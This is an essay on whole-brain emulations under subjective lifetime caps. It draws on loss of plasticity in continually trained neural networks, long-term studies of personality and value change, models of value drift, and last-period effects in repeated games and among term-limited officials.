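Artificial neural networks can gain experience without ageing biologically, so they are the most direct test of whether learning alone can cause rigidity. They consist of simple units joined by connections, and they learn by adjusting the strengths of these connections, called weights, to reduce their errors. Engineers normally train a network and then fix its weights before people use it. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) instead kept training networks on one task after another.

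In one experiment, a network was trained to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to a new pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. The tasks were equally difficult on average, so a fall in accuracy on new pairs meant the network had become worse at learning. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. The error rate had roughly doubled, and the network was learning about as well as a much simpler one with no hidden layers.

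Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting because the network failed at new tasks, not old ones. Well-tuned networks often improved over the first few tasks before they got worse, much as human workers in Hanson's account gain from experience for a while.

The same thing happened in a harder test in which the network had to learn more and more categories. At first, training on the early categories gave it an advantage over a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. That advantage was gone after 40 categories, and by 100 the experienced network was 5% less accurate than the one trained from scratch.

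A worker could become rigid even if her job never changed. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on a surface with constant friction. It improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed at every attempt.

In the failing networks, many units had become dormant, meaning they almost never responded to anything. Others had become too similar to one another. A new network starts with varied random weights, which give it many possible starting points for learning. Ordinary training gradually reduces this variety without restoring it.

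The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, renews a few of the least useful units while training continues. The program measures a unit's current contribution by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. It then updates a running score:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × current contribution

Periodically, the program picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the unit has no immediate effect on the network's output. It also protects the unit from another reset until the unit has had time to become useful.

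In the test with 100 categories, the program renewed one unit about every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units. This eliminated the loss of plasticity. Each change was tiny, but the run took about a million updates, which implies more than 5,000 renewals in that layer, ten times its number of units. The program could renew the same little-used unit many times while leaving the busiest ones alone.

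Penalising large weights also kept networks learning on the picture pairs for at least 5,000 tasks. In the walking robot, however, the penalty made the weights so small that the robot could not settle into a good way of walking. Several popular training techniques made the loss of learning ability worse. Larger networks lost less of this ability, but even the largest tested lost some.

Later research confirms that the problem depends on design. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) provides theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks do not lose plasticity if their units respond in strict proportion to their inputs. Such networks can represent only simple relationships, so they would be of little use as minds, but they show that long training need not make a network rigid. Researchers have not agreed on one cause of the loss. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual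 Learning* (2026) cites papers that attribute it to dormant units, to changes in how sharply errors respond to changes in the weights, and to a collapse in the variety of directions in which the network can learn.

These experiments show that a learning system can become rigid through training alone, with no damage or change to its hardware, so Hanson's effect is possible. They also count against his stronger claim that nobody knows how to prevent such decay at a reasonable cost, because a small change to the training program prevented it in these networks. The remedy resembles his own exception, since the network stays adaptable by replacing some of its parts, as a species does by replacing some of its members, and the mind as a whole can continue.

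Brains differ from these networks in ways that could make emulations safer or more vulnerable. People learn new things for 80 years without collapsing as the robot did, so the brain probably has some way of renewing its ability to learn. An accurate emulation would include it. But there was no selection pressure for it to last much longer than a human life, and nobody knows whether it would still work after 500 years.

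If it did fail, engineers might try resetting an emulation's least-used neurons. This might be simple enough to be one of the limited tweaks that Hanson allows, but it could remove something important. In the formula above, a contribution made 500 updates ago has less than 1% of the weight of the latest one, so a unit that matters only in rare emergencies looks useless most of the time. A surgeon might lose a procedure she needs once in 20 years, or a police officer might lose the reaction that makes her refuse a bribe. Engineers would need a better measure of usefulness before they could safely reset a person's neurons.

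### Testing an emulation directly

Emulations would allow the measurement Lemire asked for. An operator could run a copy saved at age 40 alongside the same person at 140, give both an unfamiliar job, and see which learned it faster. Dohare and colleagues used the same design to compare experienced networks with fresh ones.

The comparison would avoid both problems that divided Salthouse and Schaie. The two emulations would come from the same generation, because they would be the same person. Neither would have practised the tests, because the operator could start each test from a state saved before the emulation had seen it. If the makers had left out biological ageing, the only systematic difference would be a century of experience. The operator would have to test the emulations on several different jobs, since the older one might already know something relevant to one of the jobs.

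Good results at age 140 would not guarantee good results at age 500, as the robot's sudden collapse after millions of successful steps shows. But a volunteer running at speed 1,000 could get 100 subjective years ahead of her colleagues in 36.5 days. If she began to have trouble learning, their employer would find out before they reached the same age.

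## How far do values move with age?

An operator could measure value drift directly by asking a 40-year-old emulation and the same person at 140 the same questions about honesty, loyalty and politics, then comparing their answers. The closest substitute today is to ask living people the same questions many years apart, as psychologists and sociologists have done for personality traits, basic values such as freedom and security, and political attitudes.

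The longest records are of personality, which is different from values. A police officer could stay equally conscientious for a century while changing her mind about which laws are worth enforcing. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* found that adults' traits were fairly stable, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.80, but concluded that their politics developed separately.

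### Average change and rank order

Suppose a hundred police recruits take an honesty test at 20 and again at 60. If all of them gain ten points, the average changes but their ranking does not. If half gain ten points and half lose ten, the ranking changes but the average does not. Psychologists usually express a change in the average in standard deviations, and the stability of the ranking as a correlation, which is 1 if nobody changes place and 0 if the early scores don't help predict the later ones.

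An employer choosing someone to emulate needs the average change to estimate which way that person's values will probably move, and the correlation to judge how far to trust tests taken before the scan. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in people's later scores that their early scores predict, so a correlation of 0.3 leaves about 91% unexplained.

### Personality over half a century

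In *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), Bleidorn and colleagues combined studies of rank order in 178,503 people and of average change in 242,542. They found that the rank order of people's personality traits becomes more stable until young adulthood, with little further increase after 25. This means that people change places in the ranking about as much in later life as they did at 30. The finding therefore gives no reason to expect that a 200-year-old would hardly change at all, as might happen if stability kept rising with age.

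*Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) compared the answers 1,795 Americans gave at about 16, in 1960, with their answers 50 years later. The correlation between their earlier and later scores averaged 0.23 across ten traits, or 0.31 after correcting for measurement error. Average scores moved by 0.63 standard deviations per trait, mostly towards calmness, responsibility and consideration for others. On a typical trait, about 40% of people changed by more than measurement error could explain, but 98% changed that much on at least one trait, and 59% on four or more. So someone can stay much the same on most traits and still change on the one that matters for her job.

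An even longer study found almost no stability. Teachers in Scotland rated 1,208 children on six characteristics at about 14, and Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016) recruited 174 of them at 77 for *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*. Correlations between the early and late ratings ranged from -0.14 to 0.12. Using a more elaborate statistical model, the researchers found some stability in steadiness of mood (0.26) and conscientiousness (0.22), although the uncertainty range for conscientiousness included zero.

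Some characteristics could last for 63 years and still produce these results. Damian and colleagues point out that the teachers rated each characteristic with a single question, and that different people did the rating at 77. Participants' ratings of themselves at 77 correlated at only 0.26 to 0.48 with ratings by someone who knew them well, although both described the same person at the same time. Even a perfectly stable trait might therefore have shown no higher correlation over the 63 years.

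Studies that begin in adulthood usually find more stability. *Big Five Development From Young Adulthood to Midlife* (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) followed 1,110 Mexican-origin adults for 12 years and measured the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The table compares its results with those of the longer studies, including two earlier ones that Harris and colleagues describe.

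| People | Interval | Correlation between early and late scores | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican-origin adults | 12 years | 0.66 to 0.80 | Atherton and colleagues |
| Middle-aged men | 30 years, to age 77 | 0.28 to 0.74 | Harris and colleagues |
| Harvard alumni | 45 years, from 22 to 67 | 0.19 to 0.38 | Harris and colleagues |
| American teenagers | 50 years, from 16 to 66 | 0.09 to 0.34 | Damian and colleagues |
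| Scottish schoolchildren | 63 years, from 14 to 77 | -0.14 to 0.12 | Harris and colleagues |

A person scanned at 40 would probably change less over the next 50 years than the American teenagers did. But the difference may not be large, because the Harvard alumni were already adults when their study began and they still changed.

The direction of change is also less predictable than the American results suggest. Atherton and colleagues found small declines in all five traits, including conscientiousness and agreeableness. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight panels with 166,971 people from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. It estimates that average conscientiousness is 0.48 standard deviations higher at 90 than at 15, but that the yearly rises and falls in between add up to 1.91. Some of that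 total is probably noise, since small errors in the yearly estimates also count as movement. But if some of the reversals are real, a cap could end an emulation's run at the furthest point of a change that would later have reversed.

Wright and colleagues also asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime. Respondents expected the Big Five personality traits to change less than almost anything else on the list, but the traits changed about as much as life satisfaction and self-esteem. This strengthens the doubt, raised by *The End of History Illusion*, about whether anyone can give informed consent to a very long run.

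### Ageing, generations and events

As with mental abilities, old people's values may differ from young people's because age has changed them (an ageing effect) or because they grew up in a different time (a cohort effect). Events can also change people of all ages at once (a period effect). The three are hard to separate because age is the current year minus the year of birth. Anyone who turned 60 in 2020 was born in 1960, so researchers cannot compare 60-year-olds in 2020 who were born in different years. They therefore have to add assumptions. For example, Wright and colleagues treated age as a lasting trend and the effects of particular birth years and survey years as random departures from it.

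*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes a German panel in which people surveyed from 1990 to 1995 valued family most at around 30 and less from around 60. In 2004 and 2008, the importance of family again peaked at around 30 but then stayed fairly steady. Ageing alone can't explain both patterns, so relying on one set of surveys can be misleading.

An emulation belongs to the same generation as her original however long she runs, so we can't use differences between generations to predict how she would change. Events would still affect her, but if she ran at high speed, they would mostly be events among other emulations.

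*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) separated some of these effects by surveying the same 1,599 Dutch adults seven times over 12 years. Younger generations cared more about pleasure and comfort than older ones did, but no generation's interest in them changed during the study. A single survey would have wrongly suggested that people lose interest in pleasure as they age. Security did become more important over the 12 years, and an exciting life less important. These changes were largest among people who were 16 to 28 at the start, and the oldest people changed very little.

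Leijen and colleagues also describe a study by Milfont and colleagues (2016), who followed 3,434 adults aged 25 to 71 for three years. They came to care more about others' welfare, security and tradition, and less about novelty and independence. But in the Dutch panel, independence became more important to every generation except the oldest. The two studies covered different countries and periods, so neither establishes a general law of ageing. Studies of values have also covered much shorter periods than studies of personality. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, the longest studies of adults' values are two German ones covering 18 and 26 years.

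### Drift that spreads and drift that settles

A runtime cap protects against value drift only if the emulation's values would have moved further in a longer run, which depends on how the drift progresses over time. If many copies started from one saved state and lived different lives, the standard deviation of some value across them, such as how important they consider honesty, would show how uncertain an employer should be about any one copy.

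In a random walk, each year adds a random change, and nothing pulls the mind back afterwards:

value next year = value this year + random change

If the typical size of a year's change is σ and the changes are independent, their variances add up:

variance after *t* years = σ²*t*

The spread is the square root of the variance, so it grows in proportion to the square root of time. If the copies run for 500 years instead of 50, ten times as long, they end up √10, or about 3.2, times as far apart.

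In the other model, each mind has a set point to which it tends to return:

change in a year = −θ × distance from the set point + random change

The number θ measures how strong the pull is. If all the copies begin at the set point and drift continuously, the result is:

variance after *t* years = (σ²/2θ) × (1 − e^(−2θ*t*))

As *t* grows, the last bracket approaches 1 and the variance approaches σ²/2θ. With θ = 0.05 per year, an emulation who had moved away from her set point would move halfway back in about 14 years. The variance would approach 10σ², reaching 99.3% of that by year 50.

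| Subjective years | Spread in a random walk | Spread around a set point (θ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0σ | 0.98σ |
| 10 | 3.2σ | 2.5σ |
| 50 | 7.1σ | 3.15σ |
| 100 | 10.0σ | 3.16σ |
| 500 | 22.4σ | 3.16σ |

Reducing a cap from 500 years to 50 would cut the spread in values by 68% if they follow a random walk, but by less than 1% if they vary around a set point. Halving the final spread around a set point would require a cap shorter than three years. Shulman's police officers, who run for a day at a time, would have little time to drift in either case. A cap of a century or two makes sense as a safeguard against drift only if values keep spreading.

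Drift can be harmful even if it settles. If a spread of 3.16σ is too wide for an inspector of weapons laboratories, she will be unreliable within decades, and a cap at 200 years will come far too late. The employer would need either very short runs or a person whose values change less each year.

### Which model fits people

The two models give almost the same spread after one year, so researchers have to look for other differences between them. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) compared "active updating", which resembles a random walk, with "settled dispositions", in which people depart from a personal baseline and then return to it. They used surveys in which American adults answered the same questions three times over four years.

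If people update, their second answer should be the best guide to their third, and the first should add nothing. If they have settled baselines, the first and second answers should be equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable people are overall. A φ of 0.5 means that dispositions are settled, while a φ close to 1 means that changes last.

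In three successive surveys, 2,259 people said whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion after a rape. Between the first and second surveys, 257 of them changed their answer. If all these changes had been temporary shifts or mistakes, about half, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the only evidence of lasting change.

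About 40% of the 183 questions and scales showed no sign of updating. On most of the rest, less than 1% of people made a lasting change in two years, and the share was never above 5%. For general political outlook, there was no evidence of updating after age 30. Changes were more likely to last when something outside the person supported them. A new churchgoer, for example, makes friends at church who expect to see her again, but a private shift toward conservatism has no such support.

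These results favour settled dispositions, but small rates of change add up over a very long life. Suppose that every two years, 1% of the people who still held a view gave it up for good. After 50 years 22% would have given it up, after a century about 40%, and after 500 years 92%. A view could therefore look settled in a four-year survey even if few people would keep it for five centuries.

The method also tends to make people look more settled than they are. Mistaken answers resemble temporary changes, which pushes φ towards 0.5, and the constant α absorbs any shift that moves everyone in the same direction. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) adds that longer panels have found changes after major life transitions, which conflicts with the conclusion that lasting change is rare after the early years.

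In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues tried to settle this disagreement by asking how much people change instead of whether they do. They examined 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and found that individuals commonly changed, but generally only a little. Most of the lasting differences in their data were between people. Over the few decades that such surveys can cover, an employer would therefore gain more from choosing the right person to emulate than from replacing her often.

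The Dutch survey of values supports the same conclusion. The correlation between its first two rounds, a year apart, was 0.53. If that drop from a perfect correlation had come from lasting changes that continued at the same rate, the correlation would have fallen below 0.001 after 12 years, but it was 0.44. Most of the initial drop must have come from measurement error and passing moods, and the correlation then fell by only about 17% over the next 11 years.

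A slow random walk could also produce that decline, but it would make people less and less alike, because they would keep their early differences and add new ones. In a pure random walk, the correlation between early and late scores equals the early spread divided by the late spread. For the correlation of 0.31 that Damian and colleagues found, people would have to be about 3.2 times as spread out at 66 as they were at 16. In their data, the spread grew by between zero and 38%, depending on the trait, and part of that growth may be due to a shorter questionnaire. This evidence is not decisive, because a threefold increase would not have fit on the questionnaire's fixed scale. But the spread in calmness did not grow at all, which is hard to reconcile with a pure random walk over 50 years.

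However, *Individual Differences in Personality Trait Changes Across the Lifespan* concluded that its results challenge set-point models. It combined 229 studies of 230,492 people and found that people differed more in how they had changed when the studies covered longer intervals. This is evidence against a return to the set point within a year or two. But studies of ordinary length can't rule out a slow return, because with θ = 0.05 the spread would also keep growing for several decades.

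Researchers disagree about how much of personality is permanent. Replication Index's *Open SOEP No Significant Personality Change Over 12 Years* (2019) cites a model, built by combining smaller studies, in which stable traits account for about 70% of the reliable differences between people. If that share were permanent, correlations over time, corrected for measurement error, should never fall below about 0.7. Damian and colleagues' correlation of 0.31 is far lower. Their participants' youth probably explains some of the gap, but the low correlations among the Harvard alumni suggest it doesn't explain all of it.

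A slowly moving set point would fit both results and would be the hardest kind of drift to detect. Suppose the set point takes a random walk with yearly steps a tenth the size of the ordinary ones. After 50 years, the spread in values would be only 1% wider than with a fixed set point, which no study of people could detect. It would be 21% wider after 500 years and more than twice as wide after 5,000. People's values could therefore look settled over a human lifetime but still drift over a millennium.

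Human data don't extend much beyond a century of life, and they all come from people with ageing bodies and changing roles. These people leave school, start work, raise children and retire, and some may change their goals because they have little time left. Leijen and colleagues suggest that becoming a parent may have caused some of the change in their youngest group. An emulation who did the same job for 200 years without ageing would go through few of these transitions, so her values might change less than people's do. But shared stages of life may also help keep people's values within a familiar range, and without them hers might change more.

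Her job could change her too. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes a study of police trainees in England, surveyed before their training and nine months later. The study suggested that people who already hold a value strongly are more likely to develop it further. If a government selected an officer for her respect for order, 50 years in the job might strengthen that respect more than the government intended.

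Settled dispositions also complicate the choice of a saved state. Suppose testers choose the most honest-seeming of a thousand candidates. Part of her score probably reflects an unusually good day. If she runs for decades, she will return to her ordinary level, and her employer may mistake the decline for corruption. If the operator instead restarts her from the same state every morning, she will begin each day as she was on that good day. Testers could distinguish her usual honesty from the effect of a good day by testing states saved on several days.

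### How replacement changes a society

A society can change its values even if hardly any of its members do. Kiley and Vaisey found that many Americans changed their minds about gay marriage between 2006 and 2014. Support for legal marijuana also rose, but mostly because younger people replaced older ones.

Runtime caps would affect this kind of change because they determine how often places open for new members. For example, in a society of emulations whose members never change their minds, 20% might support some new right at the start, compared with 60% of the newly scanned people who replace them. The members' ages are evenly spread, so the same number reach the cap each year.

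| Policy | Support after 25 years | Support after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 50 years, replacement by new scans | 40% | 60% |
| Cap of 500 years, replacement by new scans | 22% | 24% |
| Cap of 50 years, each emulation restarted from her own saved state | 20% | 20% |

The shorter cap, under which no emulation works for more than 50 years, was meant to prevent value drift. It keeps the society's values fixed if new workers come from saved states, but makes those values change much faster if they come from new scans.

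How much change new scans bring depends partly on how fast the emulations run. At human speed, people scanned 50 years apart come from different generations. At 1,000 times human speed, 50 subjective years take about 18 days, so the newcomers come from nearly the same human population as the people they replace. If the emulations had developed new values in the meantime, the newcomers would pull their society back towards the values of biological humans. That might reassure humans, but the emulations could reasonably see it as a way of preventing them from having their own culture.

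Variety matters as well as turnover. If the values of 10,000 different people drift independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the spread in their average is 1% of the spread for one person. Copies of one person living in similar surroundings would tend to change in similar ways. If the correlation between their changes were 0.5, the spread in their average would be about 71% of the spread for one copy. A police force of 10,000 such copies could turn against its government almost as easily as one officer could, unless the operator kept resetting them.

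Real people also influence one another, so their changes never cancel out this neatly. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson sees no reason for the cultures of digital minds to naturally drift at very different rates from human ones, after adjusting for the faster pace of their lives. But he expects cheap travel and communication to push them towards a single world culture, though groups might add some variety by handling the transition to digital life differently. In a single culture, even emulations of very different people might drift together.

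A society could control its rate of change by mixing new scans with saved states. In the example above, with a 50-year cap and new scans as only a tenth of the replacements, support for the right would reach 24% after 50 years, the same as with a 500-year cap and new scans only. The choice of replacements therefore matters more than the length of the cap, and if emulations could vote, whoever made that choice could also choose the next majority.

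## What a known end does to conduct and to selection

A runtime cap could change how emulations behave even if their values did not change. An officer who would have stayed honest for a thousand years might take bribes in her last month because nobody could punish her afterwards. This is a last-period effect, the change in conduct when an agent knows that no future reward or punishment will follow. A cap could also change who the officers are, if people who agree to work under a cap differ from those who refuse.

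An operator could separate these effects by starting two copies from one saved state and capping one at 50 years and the other at 500. Both would begin with the same character, so if the two groups soon behaved differently on average across many such pairs, the expected end would be the cause. Researchers who study people can't copy them, so they have to look for situations in which similar people face different endings.

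### Reasoning backwards from the last day

Economists study the problem with a game called the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version from *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005), each player gets 65 points if both cooperate and 35 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets 10.

Suppose two players know they will play exactly four rounds. In round four, each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, and there is no later round in which to punish it, so both should defect. Nothing they do in round three can change that, so they should defect in round three as well, and then in rounds two and one. This reasoning, called backward induction, implies that an employer and a worker who both know the date of her deletion, and who care only about their own gains, should distrust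 each other from her first day.

A random end removes the starting point of the argument. In half of Dal Bó's sessions, a volunteer rolled a four-sided die after each round, and the game had a three in four chance of continuing. Players could always expect four more rounds, counting the current one. If each of them answers a defection by defecting ever after, steady cooperation is worth 4 × 65 = 260 points, while defecting at once is worth 100 + 3 × 35 = 205. Cooperation can last between self-interested players as long as:

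chance of another round ≥ (100 − 65) / (100 − 35) = 54%

The table gives the share of players who cooperated, leaving out the first three games of each kind, when they were still learning.

| Round | Fixed end after four rounds | Random end, four rounds expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 46% |
| 2 | 22% | 41% |
| 3 | 19% | 39% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% |

In single-round games, 9 to 10% cooperated, so players in the last of four rounds treated a familiar partner almost like a stranger they would never meet again. Small changes in the payoffs also mattered. With a 50% chance of continuing, cooperation under the payoffs above is worth 130 points and defection 135, and both players cooperated in only 3% of rounds. When Dal Bó raised the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection by ten points each, cooperation was worth 150 points and defection 145, and both players cooperated in 19% of rounds.

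Backward induction still doesn't describe the early rounds, since a third of the players began by cooperating even though they knew when the game would end. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) explains this by players' uncertainty about each other. If I think my partner may be someone who returns cooperation, I have a reason to cooperate until near the end, and she has a reason to keep me thinking so.

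Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one in which people played up to 30 games. Players gradually learned to cooperate until a certain round and then defect. With practice that round slowly moved earlier, because anyone who expects a partner to defect in round five does best to defect in round four. In an eight-round game with payoffs that favoured cooperation, cooperation fell in the last rounds but rose to almost 90% in the first.

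Longer games also make it easier to start well. Embrey and colleagues rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. Let *g* be the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, *l* the loss from cooperating with a defector, and *H* the number of rounds. A player who is choosing between cooperating until the other defects and always defecting should cooperate if she thinks the chance that her partner will do the same is at least:

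*l* / (*H* − 1 + *l* − *g*)

With the favourable payoffs (*g* = 1 and *l* = 1.42), she needs to put the chance at 42% in a four-round game and 19% in an eight-round game. If the formula held for 500 rounds, 0.3% would be enough. A worker with centuries ahead of her therefore has good reason to earn her employer's trust, even if both know the date she will stop.

An emulation has only one career, so she can't learn from earlier ones to defect sooner, as the students did, but her employer can learn from the workers who came before her. If the first hundred workers all neglect their duties in their last year, the employer will stop trusting the next one a year before her cap, and she will then have less to gain from behaving well in the year before that. Cooperation would unravel because the employer remembers earlier workers, even if every worker started from the same saved state and knew nothing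 about the others.

### Years too late for a return

The end of a run affects investment as well as honesty. Suppose an engineer's projects take 10 years to pay off. In a 50-year run, she spends the last 10 years, or 20% of her working life, unable to start a project whose results she will see. In a 500-year run, that share falls to 2%. If a firm employs 10,000 such engineers with evenly spread ages, 2,000 of them are in their last 10 years at any time under a 50-year cap, and 200 under a 500-year cap.

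Shorter caps therefore create more last periods for the same amount of work. Longer caps may not reduce the harm proportionally, because someone who has served for 490 years could have far more power to abuse in her final decade than someone who has served for 40.

Some of the lost investment can be avoided if people can sell what they have built up. An old forester will plant trees she will never fell if the saplings raise the price of her land. Similarly, an engineer who owned a share in an unfinished project could sell it to her successor and be paid for her progress. But she couldn't sell some things, such as her employer's trust in her honesty.

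At the other extreme, Shulman's police copies run for a day at most, so they spend their whole lives in the last period. The prospect of promotion or dismissal can't motivate them, so only their values keep them honest. Testers would have to examine copies who know the operator will delete them that evening, because the same person might behave better if she expected a career.

### Officials who cannot run again

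Politicians under term limits are the closest real example of people who know when their jobs will end. A Center for Effective Government primer on term limits lists two drawbacks that follow from the theory of elections. The first is that limits remove good officials whom voters would have kept. The second, which is the only last-period effect of the two, is that limits give officials still in office less reason to do a good job.

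*Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices* (Besley and Case 1995) compared American governors from 1950 to 1986 who could run again with those who could not. Taxes and spending changed when a term limit applied, though only under Democratic governors, and state income fell. When Besley and Case extended the data to the mid-1990s, they found that the effect on taxes and spending had gradually disappeared.

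Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) offered an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*. Over those decades many states had moved from a one-term limit to a two-term limit. A governor in her second and last term can't run again, but she has already won re-election once and has four years of practice, so her competence could hide the effect of her lost incentive.

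To separate the effects of accountability and competence, Alt and colleagues studied 14 states that made the change. They first compared first-term governors who could run again with first-term governors who could not. The two groups had won the same number of elections but had different incentives. Spending and taxes per person were 4 to 5% lower under those who could run again, and annual economic growth was about 0.7 percentage points higher. The researchers then compared first-term and second-term governors who were all barred from running again. Spending and taxes were 3 to 4% lower under the second-term governors, and growth was 0.45 points higher, although the growth difference could be due to chance. The two effects were therefore about the same size.

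Low taxes are a debatable measure of good government. Alt and colleagues use them because earlier research found that American voters punish governors for raising taxes rapidly. The competence effect also combines learning on the job with voters' removal of bad governors, and they could not separate the two.

A cap on emulations' subjective lifetime would threaten both incentives and competence. An employer could protect competence by starting new copies from a proven worker's latest saved state, though the lineage's age would keep rising. Starting from a saved state can't restore incentives, because every new copy also has a final year.

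Theft is a clearer sign of bad conduct than taxes. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used federal audits of Brazilian towns, where mayors may serve at most two terms in a row. Mayors who could still win re-election stole a 27% smaller share of their federal funds than mayors in their second term. In a town with average funding, the difference was about $55,000.

Ferraz and Finan tested whether second-term mayors steal more because they are abler politicians or because they have had time to learn how. They compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and with first-term mayors who had held office before. The gap was no smaller in either case. First- and second-term mayors also did not differ in kinds of mismanagement that voters would hardly notice, though they probably would have if second-term mayors had simply learned bad habits.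 In towns with local media or a public prosecutor, theft differed little between first and second terms.

The prosecutors' apparent effect is reassuring about emulations only if they survive their caps, because a court can imprison a former mayor but can't punish a deleted emulation. Deletion also removes much of the motive for theft, since the emulation can't enjoy the money afterwards. Her remaining motives are whatever she wants for other people, for a cause or for a copy that might escape the limit. A mayor's motives are therefore a better guide to an emulation who expects a long retirement than to one who expects deletion.

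Slacking may be a more common problem than crime. Alt and colleagues cite research in which retiring members of the US Congress voted less often, though studies disagree about whether they also voted differently. American state legislators who can't run again miss more votes and sponsor fewer bills than they did in earlier terms, but their votes don't become systematically more extreme or more moderate. Losing the incentive of re-election seems to have made them work less without changing what they believed.

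A known end can also usefully reveal what people want. Smart and Sturm, in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, argue that politicians with less to gain from holding office act more on their own preferences, which helps voters identify those they disagree with. They find that a two-term limit can therefore leave voters better off. An employer of emulations could learn even more, because if one copy becomes cruel to her subordinates in her last year, every other copy from the same saved state is suspect, including those with 150 years left.

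### How the time left changes what people want

A known end can change an emulation's goals as well as her rewards. The psychologist Laura Carstensen and her colleagues asked people whether they would rather spend a free half hour with a close relative, the author of a book they had just read, or a new acquaintance with whom they seemed to have a lot in common. Older people mostly chose the relative, and younger people spread their choices more widely.

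The researchers then changed how much time people imagined they had. In a 1990 study by Barbara Fredrickson and Carstensen, younger people who imagined they would soon move across the country alone chose the relative, much as older people did. In 1999, Helene Fung, Carstensen and Amy Lutz asked older people to imagine their doctor calling to say that a medical advance would give them about 20 more years, and their preference for the relative largely disappeared. Carstensen concludes that people who feel their time is short prefer what is emotionally meaningful now, while those who feel they have plenty of time invest in new contacts and knowledge.

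For an emulation, this could look like rigidity. A 190-year-old with a cap at 200 might refuse to learn a new programming language because she would rather spend her last decade with her friends, and her employer might conclude that her mind had become less flexible. If the employer extended the cap and she then agreed to learn the language, that conclusion would be wrong. The shift favours people she is already close to, though it does not make her more selfish. That might suit a team of nurses better than a team of treaty inspectors, who should be as fair to strangers as to friends.

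These experiments concern imagined endings and choices of company, which differ greatly from conduct at work. *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience* (Sunde, Falk and Hermle, 2026) examined real differences in expected lifespan among 80,000 people in 76 countries, comparing people of the same age and sex and allowing for general differences between countries. People with ten more expected years of life were, on average, more patient by 16% of a standard deviation, meaning more willing to wait for a larger reward. Longer life expectancy had no significant link with altruism or trust.

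This is a correlation, and Sunde and colleagues do not claim it proves that expecting a longer life makes people more patient. It also can't be extrapolated linearly to emulations, because moving a cap from 50 years to 500 would then raise patience by more than seven standard deviations, far outside the human range. The study does suggest that a worker with less time ahead of her could become more impatient without becoming less kind.

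### Who would agree to a cap

Impatience also affects who volunteers. Suppose that a candidate could otherwise live indefinitely, that every year would be equally good, and that she cares less about later years at a constant rate *r* per subjective year. A cap at *T* years takes away this share of the value she sees in her future when she signs:

share lost = e^(−*rT*)

| Yearly discount rate | Cap of one day | Cap of 50 years | Cap of 200 years | Cap of 500 years |
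|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | over 99.9% | 22% | 0.2% | almost nothing |
| 0.5% | over 99.9% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

With a cap at 200 years, the most impatient of these candidates loses almost nothing, while the most patient loses four fifths of what she hoped for. If an employer offers both the same terms, the impatient candidate is far more likely to accept. A long cap could therefore unintentionally fill trusted posts with short-sighted people.

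A cap of one day is different. Even very impatient people care about next week, so someone who agrees to it must have a reason other than impatience, and Shulman describes several. Many people who have thought about survival agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that identity itself is unimportant, and that what matters is a continuing chain of memories, intentions and character. Someone who holds a broad version of this view would see losing a day's copy as mere forgetting. Others might regard each deletion as a real death and accept it anyway. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her projects.

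A candidate might agree to a lifespan of any length because she has no better offer. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, she might accept a one-day lifespan because the alternative is never to run at all. Her agreement would then show little about her patience or loyalty.

An employer could try to find out which kind of person she had hired by offering a copy, some hours before its deletion, a choice between a pleasant afternoon and writing careful notes for its successor. A copy that had accepted the cap out of impatience would probably take the afternoon. One that cared about its successors would write the notes, though it might care much less about the public they all served.

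### Who would prosper under it

Among those who consent to enter the population, competition determines whose copies become most numerous. Shulman expects self-sacrificing minds to win in an unregulated market. They would let an employer delete and replace them whenever that raised output, and with wages near the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let them outbid everyone else for machines. He adds that a person need not start out self-sacrificing. Someone who cares only about her own future selves, and is about to become two copies, has a selfish reason to train each copy to care about the other as much as about itself, because that would serve her best.

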